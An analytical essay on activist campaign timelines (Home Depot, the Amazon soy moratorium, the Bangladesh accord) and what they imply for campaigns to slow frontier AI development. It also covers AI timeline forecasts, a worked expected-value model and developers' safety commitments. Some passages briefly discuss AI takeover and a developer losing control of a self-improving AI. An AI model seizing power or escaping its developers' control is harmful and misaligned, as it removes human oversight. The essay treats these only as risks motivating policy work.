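In the 1990s Home Depot sold more lumber than any other retailer in the world, including old-growth wood from forests that nobody had logged. Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, describes a two-year campaign that ended on 26 August 1999, when the company's chief executive, Arthur Blank, promised to stop selling wood from environmentally sensitive areas.

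The group had started much earlier. Rainforest Relief, a smaller organisation that also campaigned against Home Depot, dates the first pressure to 1991, over a tropical plywood called lauan. Home Depot's head of environmental affairs, Mark Eisen, pushed for more certified wood and tested a door with a different facing. Sympathetic insiders can advance a cause, as King argued, but the progress at Home Depot depended on Eisen, and the company dropped the work after he left around 1994.

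Rainforest Action Network tried again in 1997. BuildingGreen's *Old-Growth Redwood Boycott* (1997) reported that the group launched a boycott with the Sierra Club and Greenpeace on 10 February and wrote to 7,000 lumber dealers, architects and others who chose building materials. Less than three months later, on 8 May, Home Depot told environmental groups that it had stopped dealing in old-growth redwood, according to Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood*. The company did not keep its word, which became one of the reasons for the protests that began in October 1998. That December, San Diego Earth Times' *Fueling the chain saws* listed the forests that loggers had cleared since Home Depot's original commitment.

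The quick promise therefore protected very little forest, but it gave campaigners a specific failure to publicise. A broad coalition held five national days of action between 1997 and 1999, as Multinational Monitor recorded. Activists picketed 150 stores, and some abseiled from the roofs or chained themselves to piles of wood, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Good wood' labeling*. In May 1999 a shareholder resolution asking for a phase-out won 11% of the vote. Trillium Asset Management, one of the investors behind it, notes that Blank's announcement came three months later.

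Home Depot set itself a deadline of the end of 2002, a little over three years away. According to Grist, Blank said the company would absorb any added costs rather than raise prices, but he didn't estimate those costs. They were probably modest for a company with $45 billion in sales in 2000, because it could replace much of the wood with other lumber. Home Depot accounted for less than 10% of the world's retail lumber sales, according to edie, but its decision influenced the rest of the market. Lowe's and IKEA, the next two largest buyers, made similar commitments within a year.

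Nobody could enforce the pledge in court. Rainforest Action Network said it would watch Home Depot's progress, and Trillium met senior managers every year to ask about it. The policy survived but didn't become much stricter. In 2022 NRDC, an environmental group, complained that it was still "firmly rooted in 1999" and that the company was complicit in the destruction of Canada's northern forests. This counts against the idea that one concession leads to the next, since campaigners had 23 years to build on this one.

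### The Amazon soy moratorium

Greenpeace investigated soy farming in the Amazon for three years before it published *Eating Up the Amazon* on 6 April 2006. On the same day, activists in chicken costumes walked into McDonald's restaurants in seven British cities to draw attention to the soy in chicken feed. McDonald's soon joined Greenpeace in pressing its suppliers and formed an alliance with other European food retailers. Together they got Cargill, ADM, Bunge, Dreyfus and Amaggi, which handled most of Brazil's soy trade, to negotiate. By 25 July, 110 days after the report came out, the traders had agreed that for two years they would not buy soy from newly deforested land in the Amazon.

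Greenpeace's *Soya traders agree moratorium on Amazon deforestation following customer pressure* (2006) warned that a two-year ban could be "no more than a token gesture" and demanded that it continue until Brazil had lasting protections in place. The ban was still strict. *Soybean Boycott in the Amazon Region* (2006), a cable from the US Embassy in Brasilia, called it remarkable that traders would refuse even soy from land that farmers had cleared legally. It also noted that the traders had no way to track deforestation farm by farm or keep soy from deforested land separate.

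Campaigners had thus won a costly constraint before anyone could check whether companies were complying. Traders and environmental groups developed the monitoring afterwards and repeatedly extended the ban until 2016, when they made it indefinite. This weakens the argument that AI campaigners must win access for outside evaluators before they can ask for a limit on development. They can win the limit first and build the checks during its initial term, although some companies may cheat in the meantime.

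The traders themselves gave up little. Only 4.9% of Brazil's soy grew in the Amazon in 2006, and farmers there could expand onto already cleared land. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) puts such land at 9.7 to 15 million hectares. The Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the moratorium. The paper also found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas under the moratorium and in nearby areas outside it.

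According to the same study, nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon directly replaced forest before the moratorium, and almost none did afterwards. The researchers estimated that the ban reduced deforestation in areas where soy might spread by 35%, or 1.8 million hectares, during its first ten years, although some of the pressure may have moved to other regions such as the Cerrado savanna. WWF-Switzerland helped pay for the research, and one of its authors works for WWF-Brazil, which defended the moratorium in court. However, the researchers compared what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the ban, which few campaign histories attempt.

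The moratorium ended in January 2026 after almost 20 years. Soy farmers had long objected that it was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, passed a law withdrawing tax breaks from companies whose environmental standards went beyond the law. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) recounts that the traders' association, Abiove, then withdrew. Abiove said individual companies could stay if they gave up the tax breaks, but by July the moratorium's website no longer listed any signatories.

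On 12 August, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws and also declared the moratorium constitutional. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws*, noted that Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense. On 30 November, Garattoni (2026), in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, still described the moratorium as abandoned. Rausch and colleagues expect its end to cause about 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, give or take nearly half that amount.

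Baron and Diermeier's model explains both the start and the end of the agreement. In 2006 the soy traders risked losing European customers if they refused, and they could pass most of the burden on to people who hoped to profit from clearing forest. Those people had political allies, who eventually made it expensive for the traders to comply. An AI agreement that lasted 20 years would extend beyond the period covered by most of the forecasts that worry campaigners, so they might gladly accept one that ended the same way. But AI developers have far more money at stake than soy farmers, and opponents of a limit may turn a government against it sooner.

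### The Bangladesh factory safety accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,138 workers. It had housed five factories that made clothes for Western brands. Nineteen days later H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, announced that it would sign a contract with trade unions on factory safety. Almost 40 other companies announced in the following hours and days that they would sign too, and the parties signed the contract on 23 May.

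Unions and labour groups had worked on the contract for three years. *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, which both helped create the Accord, traces it to a fire that killed 21 workers in February 2010. That April, labour groups published demands that contained many of the final terms, including expert inspections and public reports. Buyers came to meetings in Dhaka but agreed to little. After another fire killed 29 workers in December, the groups began to turn their demands into a contract.

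Only two companies signed the Bangladesh fire and building safety agreement before the Rana Plaza factory collapse: PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo that September. The agreement needed at least four major buyers to take effect. Gap had helped write the text but decided in October to run its own programme. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020) attributes the refusal to Gap's unwillingness to make binding commitments. In November, a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 112 people, but no other companies signed. Walmart, Tesco and two other retailers instead proposed a vaguer scheme of their own.

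On 29 April, after the Rana Plaza collapse, the brands and unions held a meeting in Geneva that they had arranged before the disaster. They appointed a committee to draft a joint agreement by 5 May, but it soon became clear that they would not agree on the main principles. The unions then revised their existing contract and gave companies until 15 May to accept it. Campaigners concentrated on H&M first, and it gave in two days before the deadline.

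At the companies' request, the unions dropped a rule that a brand leaving an unsafe factory should try to move its orders to another factory in Bangladesh. In return, the companies agreed to a five-year programme instead of a two-year one. The unions kept independent inspections, public reports and binding arbitration.

The cost to each brand was noticeable but limited. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) capped a company's contribution to running the programme at $500,000 a year. Brands also had to make sure their factories could afford repairs, and to drop any that refused to take part. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) reported an estimate by labour groups, made for the earlier version of the agreement, that brands could cover the repairs by paying factories roughly 3% more a year.

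The Bangladesh Accord had stronger enforcement than the Home Depot and soy agreements. If a committee of brands and unions with a neutral chair could not settle a dispute, either side could take it to arbitration and then ask a court in the company's home country to enforce the result. The unions brought cases against two brands in 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that both settled more than a year after the cases began. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*.

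By October 2018, after more than five years of work, factories had reported or inspectors had verified repairs to 90% of the hazards found in the first round of inspections. Many factories were behind schedule. Brands and unions renewed the arrangement in 2018, 2021 and 2023, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. In September 2026 the International Accord, which oversees the arrangement, announced that 300 brands had signed the current version, which also covers Pakistan. Hundreds of Bangladeshi factories still had unrepaired hazards, according to an April statement reproduced with International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*. The parties were then preparing to negotiate an extension beyond 31 December.

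### When the clock starts

The same campaign can look fast or slow depending on which date counts as its beginning.

| Campaign | From the earliest known work to the pledge | From the final push to the pledge | After the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Depot | About eight years, from the first pressure in 1991 | About ten months, from the protests of October 1998 | Deadline a little over three years later |
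| Amazon soy | More than three years, including Greenpeace's investigation | 110 days, from the report of April 2006 | Ban applied from the next crop season; monitoring came later |
| Bangladesh accord | About three years, from the demands of April 2010 | 19 days, from the collapse of Rana Plaza | 90% of the first hazards repaired after five years |

A new group with a new demand should plan on roughly the longer figures. AI campaigners have been asking for a pause since 2023, so they have already prepared for about as long as the labour groups had when Rana Plaza collapsed. A quick agreement is therefore possible, but campaigners may not be able to predict it, just as the labour groups could not have known in early 2013 that they were weeks from winning.

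After the pledge, how long companies took to comply depended on what they had to change. Soy traders could refuse a shipment at once, while factories had to install fire doors and strengthen buildings. Pausing the training of an AI model is more like refusing a shipment.

### What shortened the wait, and whether AI developers are similar

In the soy campaign, a few companies controlled most of the market. Five traders could reach an agreement among themselves, and the companies that eventually joined the moratorium bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated. Clothing is a weaker comparison because dozens of brands bought from Bangladesh, but H&M was large enough that its decision changed what the others did.

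However, Home Depot, the soy traders and the clothing brands were all buyers. Campaigners asked them to change suppliers or pay suppliers slightly more, and they could go on selling much the same products. A frontier developer makes the product that campaigners want to limit, so it is more like a farmer who wants to clear forest. Greenpeace persuaded the soy traders' customers rather than the farmers.

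AI campaigners could try the same approach with large companies that buy AI services. A bank or hospital group could refuse to use models from any developer that had not accepted a waiting period. It would lose little if another developer had accepted one. If none had, it would have to do without the best models, and it would probably drop its demand before any developer agreed to it.

Having a demand ready helped most in Bangladesh. Even with more than a thousand people dead and the world's press watching, brands and unions could not write a joint agreement in the week after their Geneva meeting, so they used an existing text. This supports the advice to draft AI bills and contracts before a crisis, and it suggests how specific they should be. The unions' text specified who would inspect, when inspectors would publish their reports and how an injured party could enforce the terms, all of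 which a demand like "Freeze AI Now" would leave to a committee.

The role of disasters is harder to apply to AI. Fires in Bangladesh killed 21, 29 and more than 112 people before Rana Plaza, yet the contract still had only two signatures. Campaigners can't assume that the next serious AI incident will be enough to move companies, and the incidents of 2026 have caused nothing like Rana Plaza's loss of life. Waiting for a disaster on that scale is also a poor plan for anyone who fears one from which people could not recover. The Home Depot and soy campaigns didn't need a disaster, because customers cared about forests and the companies cared what their customers thought.

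The Bangladesh pledge took longer to win because it was a binding contract, which Gap refused to sign for that reason. The contract helped later, when the unions could take a brand to arbitration instead of starting a new campaign. AI campaigners who want something similar need a partner with the right to sue, but most AI developers have no obvious counterpart to the unions. The campaigners would also need faster rulings. A delay of more than a year is tolerable in a dispute over fire doors, but an AI company could train and release several models in that time.

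The joint signing by rivals is the part of these campaigns that fits AI best. A shared deadline like the unions' 15 May would ease developers' fear of being overtaken, because no company that committed would have to act alone for long. In Bangladesh, one large buyer's signature started the rush of other brands to sign. The first AI developer to commit would take a bigger risk than a clothing brand, which could survive paying 3% more for shirts if no rival followed.

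Signing together can also create legal trouble. *Sustainable soy* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) reported that Brazilian authorities were investigating the soy traders under anti-cartel laws for cooperating on deforestation. The case ended only when the Supreme Court closed all proceedings over the moratorium, including those at the antitrust agency, according to O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026). AI developers that agreed to delay their products would invite a similar, perhaps stronger, complaint, because customers would visibly get less. A government could protect them by authorising the agreement in advance, but campaigners would then need to win over that government as well as the companies, which is likely to take longer than 110 days.

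Companies that join an agreement as a group can also leave it as a group. The soy traders left theirs in January 2026, and 18 British restaurant chains abandoned their chicken pledge a month later. A penalty for leaving would help, but only the Bangladesh accord had one that an outside party could enforce.

### Famous victories are a selected sample

People remember the Home Depot, soy and Bangladesh campaigns because they won, and partly because they seemed to win quickly. Failed campaigns rarely get a written history. The groups that won also wrote much of the record, and they have reason to begin the story when their tactics started to work.

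In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, ten win after one year, 30 win after ten years and 60 never win. If the one-year wins are the famous ones, someone who studied only those would conclude that a campaign takes a year. Someone who studied all 40 wins would calculate an average of nearly eight years. Neither would find the figure that someone with short AI timelines needs, which is a new campaign's one-in-ten chance of winning within a year.

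The three fast cases show that campaigns don't always need a decade, but not how often they move this fast or whether copying their methods would speed up another. Other groups may have had a ready text, a concentrated market and a disaster, and still won nothing.

No published study seems to have measured the time from first demand to pledge across a large set of campaigns that includes the failures. The 60 campaigns that Woods traced would be a useful start if somebody added the dates of the first request and the pledge. Researchers would need to list campaigns when they began and count the unfinished ones as still running, or they would repeat the error in the 6.57-year average for restaurants' egg pledges. They would also have to decide what counts as one campaign, since Home Depot could be counted as one eight-year success, or as a failure of about three years and a later success that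 took two and a half.

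## How many campaign steps fit before transformative AI

In other industries, a single campaign step took anywhere from a few weeks to more than 20 years, depending on the campaign and on when one starts counting. Forecasts of how long AI campaigners have vary about as widely. In November 2026, one group expected AI to take over AI research by the end of 2027. In a survey that spring, the median expert gave 2050 as the likely date for AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work. The forecasters disagree partly about speed, but they are also predicting different events.

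### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project gives one of the earliest dates, forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help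 alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

They then used several methods to project when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Adjusting the group's main model to match METR's estimate gives February 2027, or somewhat later if the model is also adjusted to match the slower pace of last May. The dates agree fairly well, but several of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

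METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

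Other people who read METR's findings reached similar or slightly later dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until developers are much better at alignment and security.

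Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, expect more time. In the second half of 2026, their median date for the first "general AI system" was 8 November 2030. They gave it a one-in-four chance of arriving before late March 2028 and the same chance of arriving after October 2036. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition behind this question. An AI has to show general robotic skills to qualify, which may delay the date, but it doesn't have to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. An AI could therefore meet the definition without being able to automate research, or automate research well before it met the definition.

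The longest of these timelines come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey held between 20 April and 11 May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, gave 2047.

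The panel also answered a question closer to the original meaning of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would have at least as much impact as agriculture by 2040. If that figure is right, campaigners have a 65% chance of having more than 13 years before AI has that much impact.

The panel may expect AI progress to be too slow. It answered months before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. The panel's short-term forecasts fit this pattern. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured a model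 at just over three hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. However, forecasters can underestimate a year of progress on software tasks and still be right about when AI will do nearly every desk job.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that advanced AI is transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. If employers are slow to adopt AI, campaigners worried about mass unemployment could have years to act after the technology exists. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals makes little difference to campaigners worried that a developer will lose control of an AI that does its own research, because that danger starts inside the developer.

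### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Campaigners who plan around a published date also have to expect it to change. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, moved their forecasts later during 2025, as did the Metaculus community, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster in the comparison who made a revision, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their forecast earlier.

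*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) provides some of the evidence for later dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, they had revised the 65% figure to about 75%.

Their forecasts for an Automated Coder, the project's coding milestone, moved by more. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had estimated. Kokotajlo, impressed by a new Anthropic model, also lowered his estimate of how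 long the tasks an Automated Coder must handle would be. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland.

Kokotajlo's median had therefore moved about two years closer in roughly eight months. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed a similar path. It was April 2030 in early 2025 and 2033 when 80,000 Hours checked it in February 2026, and it later returned to 2030.

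An 18-month campaign would have started and finished under quite different forecasts, which is a reason to be careful about changing a campaign's demand each time a median moves. The medians also leave out how unsure the forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### Which intervals carry over to AI

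The interval between a pledge and its deadline shrinks the most for AI. An egg producer has to build barns before it can meet its pledge, whereas a developer can delay a training run without building anything. But the developer may need a way to prove that it is complying, and it may refuse to start until its rivals agree to do the same.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests how long verification could take. Even with the company's cooperation, METR needed 11 weeks to estimate the pace of internal research, and its plausible range was 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. If Anthropic had promised to stay below 1.5 times, campaigners could not have told from this estimate whether it had kept its promise. They would also have had to settle what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question Lorica raises about regulation. Delays also matter more as AI speeds up, because a company progressing at twice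 its old pace would make 22 weeks of progress, at the old rate, during an 11-week evaluation. Evaluators who already had access and a tested method would presumably be quicker.

Getting rivals to agree could take longer. If each company's promise depends on the others, the pledge takes effect only when the last one agrees. If five developers each had an 80% chance of agreeing within six months, and decided independently, the chance of all five agreeing in that time would be only 33%. The real chance would be higher because one company's signature makes the next more likely, as it did among clothing brands in Bangladesh. An international agreement would probably take longer still, because campaigners cannot set a deadline for talks between the United States and China.

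The time from demand to pledge may not shrink at all, because campaigners need people to put enough pressure on a company that refusing would hurt it. *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (Leong, 2022) adds up the delays for a hypothetical local group that trains AI safety researchers. The total is 19 years: two to develop its programmes, two to expand them, five to run them, five for members to become capable researchers, and five for them to do useful work. Campaigners probably need less training than researchers, and a group can recruit people who have already run campaigns elsewhere. One reader replied that, if timelines are short, the best time to recruit undergraduates has already passed, but that approaches to executives and policymakers follow a different schedule.

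Campaigners can also make their next demand without waiting. An AI step could therefore be much shorter than a step in the egg campaign, but it would probably take longer than a developer needs to postpone a training run. The soy traders' 110 days is an optimistic estimate for a well-prepared group, and it leaves out the years of preparation. Two years would still be fast for a new group.

The number of steps that fit depends on the length of a step and the milestone. The figures below are the number of complete steps that fit, one after another, from December 2026 to the end of 2027 for the first milestone and to the median date for the others.

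| Length of one step | Superhuman AI researcher, by the end of 2027 | First general AI system, November 2030 | AGI that most of the expert panel recognises, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 3 | 11 | About 70 |
| Two years | 0 | 1, and almost a second | 11 |
| Ten years | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Twenty years | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the AI Futures Project's date leaves too little time for even one two-year step. If Metaculus's date is right, campaigners could complete a cheap step and nearly finish a moderate one, but not start the costly one. If the expert panel is right, they could follow much the same gradual approach as the animal groups, provided each step took years rather than decades.

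### A worked example

A median date is a poor deadline because there is an even chance that transformative AI will arrive before it. Campaigners can compare strategies better by estimating how likely they are to have enough time for each step.

A campaign has three steps: an undemanding commitment, a moderate one and a demanding constraint. Campaigners must win each step before attempting the next, and each attempt has a 60% chance of success. The first step provides 5% of the full value, the second adds 15% and the third adds the remaining 80%. A step is worth nothing if it finishes after transformative AI arrives. The chance that transformative AI has not arrived is 75% at the end of the first step, 50% at the end of the second and 30% at the end of the third.

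Let *p*ₖ be the chance of winning step *k* after winning the earlier ones, *v*ₖ the value it adds, and *S*ₖ the chance that transformative AI has not arrived when it ends. The expected value of the sequence is

*V* = *p*₁*v*₁*S*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂*v*₂*S*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*v*₃*S*₃.

With these numbers,

*V* = (0.6 × 0.05 × 0.75) + (0.36 × 0.15 × 0.5) + (0.216 × 0.80 × 0.3) ≈ 0.10.

The sequence is therefore worth about a tenth as much as a victory that was certain to come in time. Campaigners have a 21.6% chance of winning all three steps with unlimited time, but only about a 6.5% chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives.

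They could instead demand the whole package at once. If that has a chance *q* of success, and *S* is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived when the campaign ends, the direct demand is worth *qS*. It is the better choice when

*q* > *V* / *S*.

| Assumption | Value of the sequence | Direct demand is better if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 0.26 | 26% |
| Direct demand takes as long as one step | 0.10 | 14% |
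| Direct demand takes as long as two steps | 0.10 | 20% |
| Faster steps, direct demand takes as long as one | 0.19 | 21% |

In the last row, faster steps raise the three chances of having enough time to 90%, 80% and 70%.

The deadline favours the direct demand because most of the sequence's value comes at the end, when time is most likely to have run out. But a costly demand may well take longer to win than a cheap one. If it took as long as the whole sequence, campaigners would need at least a 34% chance of success to justify it, more than they would need with no deadline. So a short timeline favours a costly demand only if campaigners can win it fairly quickly.

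The first row of chances roughly matches Metaculus forecasts if the three steps end in about March 2028, November 2030 and 2035. Campaigners who believe the AI Futures Project would have to finish the first two steps by about the end of 2027 to have the same chances. Those who trust the expert panel have much longer. The panel gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, so the overall chance by 2039 is roughly 20%. If these campaigners could finish all three steps by then, the direct demand would be worth choosing only if its chance of success was at least 21%, even if it took no longer than one step.

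People may disagree even more about how valuable the small wins are. If the three steps were equally valuable, the sequence would be worth 0.23, and a direct demand that took as long as one step would need a 31% chance of success to match it. Someone who expects short timelines may therefore still prefer to escalate gradually if they think disclosure rules and outside testing prevent much harm, while someone who thinks only a pause would help may prefer the direct demand even on long timelines.

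The formula also leaves out what campaigners can do after a failure. If a direct demand fails after one step's time, they could then start the sequence with a cheap commitment and might still win the first two steps. The direct demand therefore needs only about a 10% chance of success instead of 14%, assuming that the failure does not damage their later chances. Campaigners could also retry a failed step in the sequence, which would make the sequence more valuable.

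The formula also omits the possibility that the chances of success depend on how fast AI improves. Rapid improvement may alarm the public and make a costly demand easier to win, but developers would also have more to lose by accepting it. The formula gives a constraint full value even if it takes effect a day before transformative AI arrives, when it would probably achieve little. It also assumes that companies keep their promises, and it ignores the possibility that a constraint could delay transformative AI and leave more time for later steps.

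### Planning over a spread of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, published in 2026 by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a broad range of dates for transformative AI rather than for a short or long timeline. He defines transformative AI as a system that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will take between three and 100 years.

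Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree, and nobody has good grounds to assume that their own side has the best judgment. Many of those people are also individually unsure. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would have arrived by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord converts the forecast into American presidential terms, with a 28% chance that such an AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for it would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

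The same mistake can distort a choice between campaign demands. Suppose campaigners are equally likely to have time for exactly one step or for all three. With the invented values from the worked example, a one-step direct demand is worth making if its chance of success exceeds 3% when there is time for one step, or 26% when there is time for three. Campaigners who don't know how much time they have should use a threshold of about 14%. If they were sure that time was short, they might wrongly make a demand with a 5% chance of success, and if they were sure that it was long, they might wrongly reject one with a 20% chance.

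Ord also thinks people concerned about AI undervalue projects that take years to pay off, such as building a movement. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect. Since he sees a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, the book keeps about 80% of its value. He expects the best five-to-ten-year project to remain a person's best option about half the time, even after allowing for the risk that it comes too late.

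A shorter forecast makes this calculation much less favourable. If the Metaculus forecast is right and its milestone is the relevant one, a five-year project keeps a little under half its value. Ord also wrote before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Since then, the AI Futures Project has raised its estimate of the chance that AI will outperform top experts before 2028 to between 35% and 65%. Someone who gives that forecast much weight should discount a five-year movement heavily, but not to zero.

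Campaigners could also prepare for a later date in other ways. Ord warns that if people hear 2027 as a firm prediction and the year passes without a transformation, they may dismiss everyone who mentioned it. A campaign can reduce this risk by saying that AI might become dangerous soon, not that it will in a given year. He also recommends relying less on today's particular conditions, because the leading companies may change. A promise from one of today's frontier developers could be worth little in 2035 if another company, or a government project, has taken the lead. The worked example also leaves this out, since it gives a promise the same value regardless of its age.

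People who accept a wide range of dates might still concentrate on the early ones, when the danger seems greatest and fewer people are ready to deal with it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines that argument by comparing how much good a given effort would do (its "leverage") if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

If AI research takes longer to automate, people who want to reduce AI's risks have more time to gather money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which has funded much work on AI risk, has reportedly grown by 10% to 25% a year. After eight years at those rates, it would be between two and six times as large. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to prepare, so each extra campaigner might make less difference. People concerned about AI safety might also have less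 influence over the leading developers than they do now.

The authors also estimate that, if people avoided an AI takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden change in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The authors have little confidence in these numbers and say they could have reached the opposite ranking if they had used a slightly different model or made their estimates on another day.

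One analysis concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years. Experienced people who can start work at once achieve most if automation comes early in that range, while funders achieve most if it comes later, because new organisations need time to use money well. By the same reasoning, an experienced campaigner might press for a costly constraint now while a funder pays to train campaigners for the 2030s, even if they have the same AI timelines.

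Forethought deliberately leaves out how likely each scenario is, though likelihood could matter more than the difference in leverage. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should concentrate on 2027 even if the same work would do 50% more good in the later scenario. The AI Futures Project's forecast would justify such odds, while the expert panel's would justify almost the reverse.

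## How quickly AI developers moved from cheap to costly commitments, 2023 to 2026

Campaigners' choice between a gradual and a direct approach depends partly on how fast frontier developers can adopt stronger commitments. For almost three years after mid-2023, developers published safety policies and then loosened the parts that were likely to become expensive. In the four months after July 2026, one developer went from supporting a request for tools that could slow AI to postponing the training of its next model.

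Some of these events require a company to give up far more than others. A statement describes what a company believes or wants others to do. A promise commits the company to do something later. An action changes what the company is already doing, and usually requires it to give up the most.

### Three years of promises on paper

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would test their models before release, share information about risks and guard the models against theft. The promises had no deadlines or penalties, and the leading companies were already doing much of what they had promised.

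That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company committed to stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks before another summit in Paris the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

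By the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published frameworks, and Elon Musk's xAI had released a draft. Publishing was the easy part, and it did not show whether a company would stop when its own rules required it. Even the promises about openness led to disputes. In June 2025 PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing the safety results. Sixty British parliamentarians later made the same complaint, which Google rejected.

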